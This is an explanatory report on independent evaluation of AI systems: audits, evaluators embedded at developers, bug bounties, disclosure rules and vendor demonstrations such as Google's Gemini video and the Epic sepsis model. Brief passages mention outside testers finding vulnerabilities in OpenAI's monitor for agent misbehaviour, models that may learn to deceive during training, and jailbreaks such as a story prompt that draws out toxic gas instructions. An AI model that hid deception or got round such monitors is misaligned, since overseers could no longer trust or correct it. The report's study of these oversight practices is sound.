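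Other proposals would give readers more information without changing how evaluators are paid. Staufer and colleagues' audit card is a checklist that evaluators would complete with each report. It covers who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators would also justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations.

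Staufer and colleagues accept that small evaluators with tight deadlines might struggle to complete the whole card, and that readers could not verify it. But the most useful entries would be quick to write. An evaluator could write "we had four days and the developer could veto this report" in less than a minute, and METR's recent reports have begun with statements of this kind.

AVERI's assurance levels are meant to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Level 2 requires more non-public information and covers risks across the whole company. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a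 near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

Several contributors to this proposal work for AVERI, METR or Apollo Research, which could expect more work if companies adopted it. Those contributors also know more than most people about what an evaluator can find with a given level of access. A more practical concern is that a company could advertise a level 1 audit to customers who don't know how little it covers, just as a vendor can advertise a pass without giving the score.

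Evaluators usually send their questions through the developer's own system, so the developer could see them and train on them. To prevent this, AVERI ran a pilot in the summer of 2026 that sent encrypted questions to a sealed computing environment containing Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The design kept the questions from Google and the model's workings from AVERI, which graded the answers itself.

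According to MINT Research, the extra computing cost was under 5%, and most of the expense was in legal agreements and code review. The parties could not inspect all the code, and AVERI had to trust Google's own services, in part, to confirm that the environment was secure. The pilot also gave the public no results about Gemini's safety. Still, the same method could let a government test a model with classified questions.

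### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies embed outside evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's August report for METR under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made small changes after its feedback but kept all their conclusions. The review appeared after Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, but the reviewers had begun before the announcement and worked under older terms. They expected different terms in future.

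METR published a much deeper assessment on 5 November. Its staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing the people who build its models, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones). The work must have begun by 20 August, weeks before Amodei's pledge, so the pledge can't have prompted it.

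METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. METR reported that it could publish its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The terms of the assessment allowed METR to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

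Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a good reason to withhold details of how a company accelerates AI research, but the redactions leave readers with a figure of 80% and little of the reasoning behind it. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have reached a different number from the same data.

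METR disagreed with Anthropic despite this arrangement. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for when AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and said in August that it did not believe its models had reached it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

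In October, OpenAI also let a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spend three weeks attacking the system it uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour. They discovered several new vulnerabilities. METR had done similar work at Anthropic in the spring. Both visits were temporary, and an evaluator who stayed at a company permanently would see more of what happens between releases.

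Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine models during training, because a tendency to deceive might appear partway through and no longer be visible in the final version. It doubts that developers will pay for this to find bugs, since their own engineers are better at fixing the failures developers already care about. Outsiders are most useful for examining the failures that developers have the least reason to investigate.

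Working inside a company could also make evaluators less independent. Someone who spends months with a developer's staff may come to share their assumptions, or want a job at the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for anyone who moves between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. Few people are qualified to do the work, so this rule would make it harder for evaluators to hire.

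### Whether a limited evaluation is worse than none

A company that lets evaluators in can tell customers and regulators that independent experts have tested its model, even if the experts had only four days and couldn't publish everything. A reader of Shlegeris's post compared an evaluator to someone whose sibling tells them everything. If the sibling does something seriously wrong, that person can tell their parents and lose the sibling's trust, or keep quiet and become complicit.

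An evaluation gives more false reassurance when people don't know how limited it was. Suppose half of all models have a dangerous flaw, and an evaluator who tests a flawed model finds the flaw 60% of the time in a month but only 20% in a week. If the evaluator finds nothing, the chance that the model has the flaw falls from 50% to 29% after a month's test, and to 44% after a week's. Even the short test is informative, but readers who mistake it for the long one will trust the model too much. The short test could also do harm by satisfying a regulator that would otherwise have demanded the long one.

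METR replies that evaluators and companies need to try out arrangements before anyone can formalize them. It called the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation "an excellent step forward" while warning readers not to rely on it as oversight. Its work at Anthropic supports this view, because METR obtained far more access there than pre-release tests usually provide and published a conclusion Anthropic did not share. But companies granted these terms voluntarily and could withdraw them.

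Evaluators that need less from developers can be blunter, though they may also have less information. Buck Shlegeris says that Redwood is not very dependent on official relationships with AI companies, and that losing them would be a nuisance but would not threaten its existence.

Shlegeris also considers whether evaluators should give a bad score to any developer that refuses them enough access. This would give companies a reason to be more open, as suspicious buyers do in the economists' models, but companies could also tell their staff that the evaluator is uninformed. AI Lab Watch, a site that rated AI companies, initially gave Google a low score for security because Google had disclosed little about it. This made the ratings less credible to some people at Google DeepMind.

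## Independent researchers: legal risk, bug bounties and disclosure deadlines

An independent researcher needs only an account to test a chatbot. She hasn't signed a research contract that limits what she examines or lets the developer's lawyers read her findings first. But she has to accept the developer's terms of service, and the developer can close her account. If she wants to be paid for reporting a flaw, she usually also has to accept rules about what she may publish.

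Suppose a graduate student finds the short-story flaw while using a chatbot at home. She wants the developer to fix it and would like some credit, but she can't afford a lawyer.

### Where to report a flaw

An independent researcher who finds a flaw in an AI product may have nobody to report it to. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 companies that build substantial AI products. They found that 96 of the companies had no channel for reports of any kind and only 48 mentioned AI flaws. They think this is probably because many AI vendors are young companies that put growth ahead of security procedures.

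Large developers have channels for reporting flaws, but often separate ones for different kinds of flaw. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) and the company's May 2026 policy for its public bounty give different email addresses for reporting jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know they could report flaws to OpenAI and Anthropic. Only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. The systems' forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Longpre and colleagues blame this confusion for a poor reporting culture, in which many people post jailbreaks on social media instead of reporting them.

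Documenting some flaws is legally risky. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, a researcher may commit a crime by keeping the evidence, whatever her reasons. Only one of the 12 systems, the AI Incident Database, gave any guidance on this.

### What the researcher risks

To measure how often the trick works, the student would probably write a program that sends the request thousands of times. Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that terms of service may prohibit "automatic data collection" or "reverse engineering", and that broad readings of such terms can deter people from looking for flaws.

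Stanford HAI reports that AI companies often block safety research by imposing restrictive terms or suspending the accounts of researchers who report flaws. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre of MIT said that researchers also worry about hurting their chances of getting jobs at these companies. A student who hopes to work in AI might fear losing job opportunities more than being sued.

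The main US computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids access to a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States*, ruling that people entitled to see information do not violate it merely by using that information for a forbidden purpose. In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that it would no longer charge people under the Act for good-faith security research.

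Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the department's policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". A chatbot that gives bad medical advice may have no security hole, so testing it for bad advice may not count as security research. The policy also does not stop companies from suing. Even if none ever does, a student without a lawyer may decide against doing the research because she is unsure how the law applies to her.

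### Promises not to sue

A safe harbour would remove much of this uncertainty. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asked developers to commit voluntarily not to take legal action against good-faith researchers or close their accounts. None of the seven leading developers it assessed offered comprehensive protection. The paper objected in particular to Meta and Anthropic deciding at their "sole discretion" who was acting in good faith, because a company embarrassed by a finding would be judging the researcher who made it.

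Anthropic has kept this condition. In its 2026 bounty policy, it promises not to take legal action against people who, in its "sole determination", made a good-faith effort to follow the rules. It will generally presume good faith if they keep to a published list of conditions. The promise may not cover the student, because Anthropic's safe harbour applies to research done in accordance with its general disclosure policy, which excludes adversarial testing of its models. Anthropic invites people to report jailbreaks, so it presumably does not want to sue them, but it has not clearly promised not to.

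OpenAI's terms are more helpful to the researcher. Its security bounty does not pay for flaws in a model's behaviour, but its safe harbour covers research on them if she follows the bounty's rules.

HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise to refrain from legal action against researchers, grant them limited exemptions from the terms of service and support them if a third party makes a claim against them. These promises cover only systems the company owns or controls. If the shoe shop adopted the safe harbour, the student could test its chatbot without fear of legal action from the shop, but the developer of the underlying model would not be bound. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but the field for this safe harbour is blank in its May 2026 policy record, which suggests that Anthropic had not adopted it.

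### What the bounties pay for

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay people who report flaws. In August 2024, no tech company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in its chatbots' output, according to Axios's *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). OpenAI and Anthropic now pay for reports of some of these flaws. The table compares six programmes at three developers.

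| Programme | What it pays for | What the researcher may publish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Security holes in its systems, but not model behaviour | Nothing until OpenAI authorises it, which it aims to do within 90 days |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Hijacked AI agents, leaked company information and evasion of account controls; up to $7,500 | As for the security bounty |
| OpenAI bio bounty | A single prompt that defeats the safeguards on five biology questions; $25,000 | Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement |
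| Anthropic public bounty | Security holes in its infrastructure and code, but not model behaviour | Nothing until Anthropic confirms in writing |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | Jailbreaks that work across many biology questions; up to $35,000 | Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, which also covers flaws that Anthropic has fixed |
| Google AI bounty | Security and abuse flaws, such as changing a victim's account, but not jailbreaks; up to $20,000 | Publication is possible |

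The student would probably earn nothing from any of these bounties. OpenAI's safety bounty, launched in March 2026, excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). Google does not consider a reward programme "the right format for addressing content-related issues" and asks people to report them through the product instead (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*). The two bounties that pay for jailbreaks accept participants by application and require a general method for obtaining information about biological threats, but as far as the student knows, the short-story trick works on only one question about cleaning products.

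The companies offer the largest rewards for the flaws they most want to hear about. OpenAI's security bounty pays up to $100,000, according to DIGIT, and its safety bounty pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek, a more than 13-fold difference. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a prompt that got the model to answer all five questions. If 100 equally able people entered and one won, each could expect $250 on average, apart from any smaller awards for partial success. Many participants must therefore be working partly for interest or reputation, and a confidentiality agreement makes it harder to build a reputation from the work.

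### What the researcher may not say

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives participants free use of a test version of its latest model, which helps researchers without funding. In return, participants may not disclose a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it, and Anthropic may publish anything they submit.

The rules for ordinary security holes are looser. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, but researchers must wait for its written notice, which has no stated deadline. OpenAI only aims for 90 days, so if it takes 200, the researcher can keep waiting or publish and risk losing the safe harbour, which protects only people who follow the rules.

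Researchers have complained about such terms for years. When OpenAI opened its security bounty in 2023, TechTarget noted that non-disclosure agreements deprive researchers of credit and let vendors fix flaws silently. Customers never learn that they were exposed, and other developers don't learn to look for the same flaw. But without the bounty, some of these flaws would have gone undiscovered. The agreement keeps information from the public only if the researcher would otherwise have found and published the flaw. That is most likely for people like the student, who made her discovery before she read any programme's rules.

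### How software companies came to accept deadlines

Security researchers and software companies argued about disclosure long before chatbots. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers who privately reported a security hole often got no reply, and some got legal threats. The CERT Coordination Center, founded at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, passed reports on to vendors, but vendors could still ignore them. From 1993, many researchers used a mailing list called Bugtraq to publish the full details of a hole immediately. This practice, known as full disclosure, put pressure on vendors, but it also let criminals learn about unfixed holes.

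Vendors sometimes went to court to limit disclosure. In 2005 Michael Lynn resigned from his job to give a conference talk about a flaw in Cisco's routers, and Cisco and his former employer took legal action to stop him from spreading the material further.

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the researcher tells the vendor first and publishes after a delay. CERT adopted a standard 45-day delay in 2000. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in Google's and other companies' software, started in 2014 with a 90-day limit. Under its later rules, if the vendor releases a patch in time, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the patch. If the vendor misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes anyway, though it allows a short extension when a patch is nearly ready.

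A disclosure deadline makes it almost certain that a flaw will become public on a known date, which gives the vendor a financial reason to fix it by then. Suppose a vendor saves $1,000 in engineers' time each day it puts off a repair, but would lose $200,000 in business if the flaw were published unpatched. If there is a 0.1% chance each day that somebody else will publish the flaw, a day's delay costs the vendor only $200 on average, so it keeps delaying. Once a researcher has promised to publish on day 90, the vendor loses the full $200,000 if it has no patch by that day.

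Shorter deadlines can lead to worse patches. A vendor with only ten days, for example, might release a patch that breaks its customers' systems. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models a public body, such as CERT, that decides how long to protect a vendor from publication, and it treats the length of that period as affecting both the speed and the quality of the patch.

### Whether publication speeds repair

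In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) tested the effect of disclosure using records from CERT and from SecurityFocus, which hosted Bugtraq. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch a flaw, and that instant disclosure led them to patch it almost 29 days sooner.

If a vendor has a 2% chance of finishing a patch on any given day, the patch will take 50 days on average. Increasing that chance by 137%, to 4.74%, shortens the average by 29 days, to 21.

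A 2016 post on the blog Shape of Code plotted data from Arora and colleagues covering 2001 to 2003. A simple comparison of publicly and privately disclosed flaws did not support the popular belief that vendors patch faster when flaws are made public. But the two groups may contain different kinds of flaw. If researchers report the most severe flaws privately, and vendors patch severe flaws faster, private reporting will look more effective than it is. Arora and colleagues did find that vendors patched severe flaws faster, so an estimate that accounts for severity is more informative than the raw comparison. Even that estimate does not come from an experiment, since nobody chose at random which flaws to publish.

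The researchers also found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT had not handled. CERT had established contacts at the vendors and analysed the flaws itself, so a good intermediary, as well as the threat of disclosure, may speed up repairs.

The study was about software that engineers could patch, and vendors' habits have changed since 2003. The study is good evidence that pressure worked on vendors at the time, but weaker evidence that a 90-day deadline would get an AI developer to fix a model.

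### How AI flaws differ from software bugs

A trick that works on one chatbot often works on others, because developers build and train them in similar ways. Anthropic asks researchers to send a separate report to each affected company and promises never to restrict reports about other companies' services. Piao and colleagues say that when one team reported the same flaw to several makers of commercial language models, it received little response and most of them did not fix the flaw at the time.

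If each of five developers has an 80% chance of dealing with a report within 90 days, the chance that all five will is only 33%. If any of them missed the deadline, the student would have to either publish while some models were still vulnerable or wait for the slowest company. Software researchers face the same difficulty when many products share a piece of code, which is one reason they use coordinators such as CERT.

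A bigger difference between model failures and ordinary software bugs is how hard they are to repair. OpenAI excludes model safety issues from its security bounty because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. This fairly describes many jailbreaks, which can still work in a slightly different form after a repair. Before a researcher could hold a developer to a deadline, the two would have to agree on what counted as fixed. They might settle on a failure rate below one in 100,000 across varied requests that the developer had not seen in advance.

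Many AI flaws also do not count as security bugs. Piao and colleagues found that vendors treated reports of flaws that let someone copy a model as in scope 90% of the time, compared with 45% for harmful output, 27% for jailbreaks and 17% for hallucination, the confident invention of falsehoods. Yet most of the 320 public incidents they examined involving these vendors concerned content safety, so companies were least willing to accept reports of the failures that most often reached the public.

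This classification affects what the public can look up later. Software companies number security flaws in a public list called CVE, which customers use to check what they need to patch. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers to security holes that outsiders find in its products, but not to jailbreaks or hallucinations. If it fixed the short-story flaw, customers would find no entry for it.

A software bug usually appears whenever someone repeats the same steps, but a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. For attacks that take control of a user's AI agent, OpenAI pays only if the behaviour occurs at least 50% of the time. An attack that worked once in 20 attempts would not qualify, though a criminal who tried it on 1,000 people could expect it to work on about 50. The threshold is also hard to check. If an attack works exactly half the time and OpenAI's staff try it ten times,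 they have a 38% chance of seeing fewer than five successes.

### Developers' reasons for setting limits

Every report takes the company time to review. If a company spends half an hour on each report and 5% are valid, it spends ten hours for every real flaw. The problem has grown worse as people use AI tools to produce plausible reports of flaws that do not exist. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes companies suspending their programmes because of these reports.

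Even genuine reports can also overwhelm the people who receive them. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) reports that AI had helped people find flaws so much faster that recipients could not sort and fix them all. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already withdrawn from the bounty in January, and Google stopped accepting AI-generated reports in March. Google is still interested in outside research, though. SecurityWeek reports that the company paid a record $17.1 million in bounties in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, even if individual rewards fell.

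These floods mostly concern ordinary software, but a bounty open to every jailbreak would probably attract even more reports, because anyone who can type can look for one. Many would describe answers that do little harm. Google (2023) excluded harmful answers that were already available online, and OpenAI now makes a similar exception for jailbreaks that return information easily found with a search engine. The student's gas instructions might fall under that exception, although a chatbot can give them to someone who would not have searched.

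Companies also have to protect their users' privacy. A researcher who suspects that a chatbot leaks other people's conversations may have to see one to prove it. OpenAI tells researchers who come across other people's data to stop testing, report the flaw at once and delete every copy. HackerOne adds that some privacy laws leave it unclear what counts as a data breach that a company must report, and that explicitly authorising research may help to distinguish it from such a breach.

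The hardest problem is telling research from abuse. In the company's logs, a student who asks for toxic gas instructions 3,000 times looks just like a poisoner struggling to get an answer. If the company left alone everyone who claimed to be doing research, the poisoner would claim it too. Companies that run bio bounties vet applicants in advance, but this lets the company choose who may look for flaws, and it may prefer people with well-known employers or a record of being easy to work with.

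Companies could instead judge researchers by their conduct. The safe-harbour proposal, as the Knight First Amendment Institute presents it, requires researchers to protect privacy and prevent harm, and companies to protect good-faith work even when it exposes them to criticism. Longpre and Appel would have a company publish its rules and take legal action only if it has evidence that a researcher broke them, which shifts the burden of proof to the company. This would not help the company decide within an hour whether to suspend an account, a decision that matters most when the user really is a poisoner.

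### Standard reports and a shared route

Longpre and Appel's article presents a longer 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which has 34 authors from 24 organisations. The paper found that independent researchers had no legal protection and no good way to share what they discovered. Many therefore did not report flaws, or told one developer but not the other affected companies.

The paper proposes a standard flaw report. The student would name the system, say when she tested it, describe the flaw, explain how to reproduce it and identify the policy it violates. For a flaw in a model's answers, she would also state how often it appeared, such as 3 times in 3,000 attempts. That would be more useful to the developer than a screenshot, and fairer to the student than a fixed 50% threshold.

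It also recommends that every developer run a disclosure programme covering safety and trustworthiness as well as security. Researchers could report anonymously and stay in contact with the company while it worked on a fix. Developers would publish their testing rules, promise not to sue people who followed them and offer bounties for a wider range of flaws.

A new Disclosure Coordination Center would do for AI roughly what CERT does for software. It would send a researcher's report to the developer, to other developers whose models might share the flaw, and to companies that build products on those models, then inform the public after a delay. The center would set the delay and consider requests for more time, so the developer would no longer decide alone when the researcher could speak publicly. If the center held details of hundreds of unfixed flaws, it would be an attractive target for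 thieves, and it could not make developers fix anything without legal powers.

By late 2026, the standard report was the most advanced of these proposals. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and built FLARE-AI, an open-source form with six required questions. A researcher fills it in once and can send the report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases, or download it and send it herself. Some recipients had committed to taking part, but the public version was still an early demonstration. Researchers can use FLARE-AI to report any kind of flaw, but a developer can still rule a report out of scope for payment.

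The other proposals had made less progress. HackerOne's safe harbour is close to the legal promise the researchers wanted, but companies can choose whether to adopt it. OpenAI's safety bounty covers more than its security bounty, yet excludes the most common kind of model flaw. The student could now send one report to several companies, but none of the six programmes in the table sets a date after which she may publish a jailbreak without the developer's consent.

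## Vendors and deployers: demonstrations, contracts and untested products

A business about to buy a chatbot can ask the vendor to show that it works. The vendor will often give a demonstration in which a salesperson types ten questions and the chatbot answers them all well. The contract may then forbid the buyer to publish its own test results, and once the buyer has paid, it may not want to run any tests.

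### What ten good answers prove

A demonstration shows that a system can do certain tasks. The buyer needs a random sample of tasks to learn how often the system fails in ordinary use, and an adversarial test to learn whether somebody can make it fail on purpose.

Suppose the shoe shop's chatbot fails on 5% of customers' questions. The vendor can choose ten questions that the chatbot answers well. Ten drawn at random from last month's emails would be a fairer test, but the chatbot would still get all ten right 60% of the time, because 0.95 to the tenth power is 0.60. The shop would have to ask 59 random questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

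| Share of tasks that fail | Chance that ten random tasks show no failure | Random tasks needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

If customers ask the chatbot 2,000 questions a month, a 5% failure rate means 100 wrong answers a month.

Rehearsal can make an unreliable product look good. Suppose a system fails on half of all tasks, but a task that works once will work again. A salesperson who tries thirty tasks has a 98% chance of finding at least ten that work. They drop the failed tasks because these would make a poor demonstration, and may not think of this as hiding anything. Nobody records how many they dropped. Developers who tested many versions on Chatbot Arena and released the best one benefited from the same kind of selection.

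An adversarial tester looks for the tasks a system is most likely to fail. If a shop's chatbot fails only on questions about sale items bought abroad, a tester who suspects this can find the flaw with one question. But she can't tell the shop how often customers will run into it. A determined tester might even break a system that almost never fails in ordinary use.

### Google's Gemini video

In December 2023 Google published a video, "Hands-on with Gemini", to show off its new AI model. Gemini appears to watch and comment aloud as someone draws a duck, hides a ball under a cup and plays a game with a map. Google later told the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson that it had made the video by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text" (Deseret News, 2023). According to Windows Central's *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand*, the typed prompts gave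 Gemini context that viewers never saw, and Google added the narration afterwards.

Google defended the video. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led work on Gemini, said that "all prompts and outputs in the video are real" and that Google had made it to inspire developers, as reported in HotHardware's *Google Confirms Its Awesome Gemini AI Demo Was Staged And Explains Why*. The video's YouTube description said that Google had shortened Gemini's answers and reduced the delay before them. But Business Insider found this disclaimer only on YouTube, while Google's chief executive had written a post about the demonstration on X that had more than 7 million views.

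A Google blog post also partly explained how the company had made the video, so the method was not secret. But the disclaimer covered only speed and length, and omitted that Gemini had received still pictures and typed hints instead of live video and speech. A developer planning an app to comment on live video could have watched the whole demonstration without learning whether Gemini could do that.

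### Contracts that forbid customers to publish tests

Customers could counter selective demonstrations by publishing their own test results, but some contracts forbid this. The practice began with database software. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and his colleagues published speed tests in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle then barred its customers from publishing benchmarks without permission. Other database companies copied the restriction, which lawyers still call a DeWitt clause.

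Some AI companies now use similar terms. Luma AI, which sells image and video generation, forbids customers to "publish benchmarks or performance information about the Services", according to ConductAtlas's *Prohibition on Publishing Benchmarks* (2026), which quotes terms last updated in May 2026. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies' software, seems to go further. ConductAtlas reads its terms as barring customers from benchmarking its models against competitors' models, even in private.

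Vendors have a reasonable argument for some restrictions on publishing test results. A database runs slowly with the wrong settings, so a rival could configure one badly and publish the result. An AI model's score also depends on the prompts and settings, and a fair result may be out of date a month later. But a vendor could deal with this by requiring customers who publish a score to include the version, date and settings.

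A ban on publishing test results mostly harms customers who don't test. Suppose 200 shops buy the same chatbot, and checking an answer takes two minutes. Each shop would need about two hours to check 59 answers, and all 200 would need nearly 400 hours. If the first shop could publish its results, the others could read them in a few minutes. With the ban, many will rely on the vendor's demonstration instead, so the chatbot's failures are less likely to be exposed.

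Companies may rarely enforce such bans. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* observes that people regularly violate AI companies' restrictions on the use of their models, and that the companies have done little about it beyond suspending some accounts. Suspension is a small risk for a researcher with a spare account, but a business that has built its website around the service could lose much more than it would gain by publishing a benchmark.

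### The Epic sepsis model

Epic sells records software to hospitals, including a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the model by the time *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, and sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

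Epic's fact sheet listed a score of 76% to 83% for its sepsis prediction model, but researchers measured 63%, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). The score is the chance that the model ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who does not. Guessing would score 50%, so the model's advantage over guessing was at most half what Epic had reported.

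Both numbers could be accurate. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. The Michigan team also excluded scores that the model produced after a clinician had intervened. Warnings at that point may be correct, but they come too late to help.

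Epic replied that it published accuracy measurements and information about the model's training on a website for its customers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Hospitals could therefore see more than outside researchers could, but they would still have needed to run their own tests to find out how the model performed on their patients.

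The news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. This was sensible advice, given how much hospitals differ. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

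In 2026 TechTarget reported on a review of 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, published up to August 2025. The sepsis model's average score was 65%, close to the Michigan result, which suggests that the Michigan result was not due to unusual patients. The review covered several years of studies, so its average may be a poor guide to the revised model's performance.

### Workado's 98% claim

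The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, brought a simpler case against Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text for $49 a month and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (August 2025), alleges that Workado had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted.

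Students in Norway built the model behind Workado's AI detector for an undergraduate thesis and put it online. They trained it on summaries of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado based its accuracy claim on the students' results for academic text, but it sold the detector mainly for checking marketing copy and other plain writing. The students had also published results for non-academic text, where the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and it identified only 53.2% of the AI-written passages.

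The FTC told the public that the detector "did no better than a coin toss", which is a little unfair. If the students' test used equal numbers of human and AI texts, and both figures came from that test, the detector wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human writing, while a coin toss would have flagged half. That difference matters a great deal to a student whose teacher uses the detector to look for cheating, but it doesn't justify the claim of 98.3%.

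Workado settled the case, so no court ruled on the allegations. The final order bars it from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence, which it must keep. It must also email customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance. The evidence requirement applies only to claims, so a company that makes none about accuracy does not need evidence of it.

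The FTC opened more than a dozen cases over exaggerated or invented AI capabilities in 2025, according to Mondaq's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026). Many recent cases concern claims made to other businesses, so the shoe shop might benefit from such enforcement too. Some cases don't require a performance test. For example, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over charges that they deceived customers about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening".

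The FTC has become less willing to act against a product on the grounds that people might misuse it. In December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, whose software could write large numbers of fake customer reviews. It still pursues false claims about what AI products can do (Skadden, *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A vendor therefore takes a bigger legal risk by inventing a test score than by not testing.

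### Why a deployer may prefer not to look

A manager who chose a chatbot and persuaded the directors to pay for it has a reason not to test it, even though the company has to live with its flaws. The manager would have to tell the directors about a bad result after the money had been spent. A flaw is also easier to put up with when nobody has measured it and described it in a written report.

The deployer may also bear only a small part of the harm. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the shop's chatbot has a flaw that would cost the shop $4,000 in lost sales and its customers $30,000. A test costs $3,000 and replacing the chatbot costs $15,000. The shop would not spend $15,000 to save $4,000, so the test is worth nothing to it. If the shop had to compensate its customers, the flaw would cost it $34,000, and replacing the chatbot would save it $19,000. With a 30% chance of that saving, the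 test would be worth $5,700 to the shop, which is more than its $3,000 price.

Some errors save the deployer money. Williams and Scurrell mention allegations from 2023 that an insurer used predictive algorithms to systematically deny elderly patients care after they left hospital. If the allegations are true, each wrongful refusal saved the insurer the cost of treatment, at least until somebody challenged it. Such an insurer has much more reason to look for wrongful approvals than for wrongful refusals.

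Test records can also become evidence in court. If the shop's tests show that its chatbot invents refund policies and the shop keeps using it, a customer's lawyer may be able to obtain the test report. A shop that never tested has no report to hand over. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* makes a similar point about logs of AI systems in use, which could expose companies to liability if disclosed. But the same records would help a deployer that found a flaw and fixed it promptly.

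Vendors are trying to shift more of the risk to deployers. PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk* describes software companies adding terms that disclaim responsibility for what their AI features produce. PromptArmor sells services to worried buyers, so it has an interest in drawing attention to such terms. If the terms are enforceable, a deployer that has to compensate a customer may be unable to recover the money from the vendor, so it has a stronger reason to test the product before buying.

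### How many deployers test

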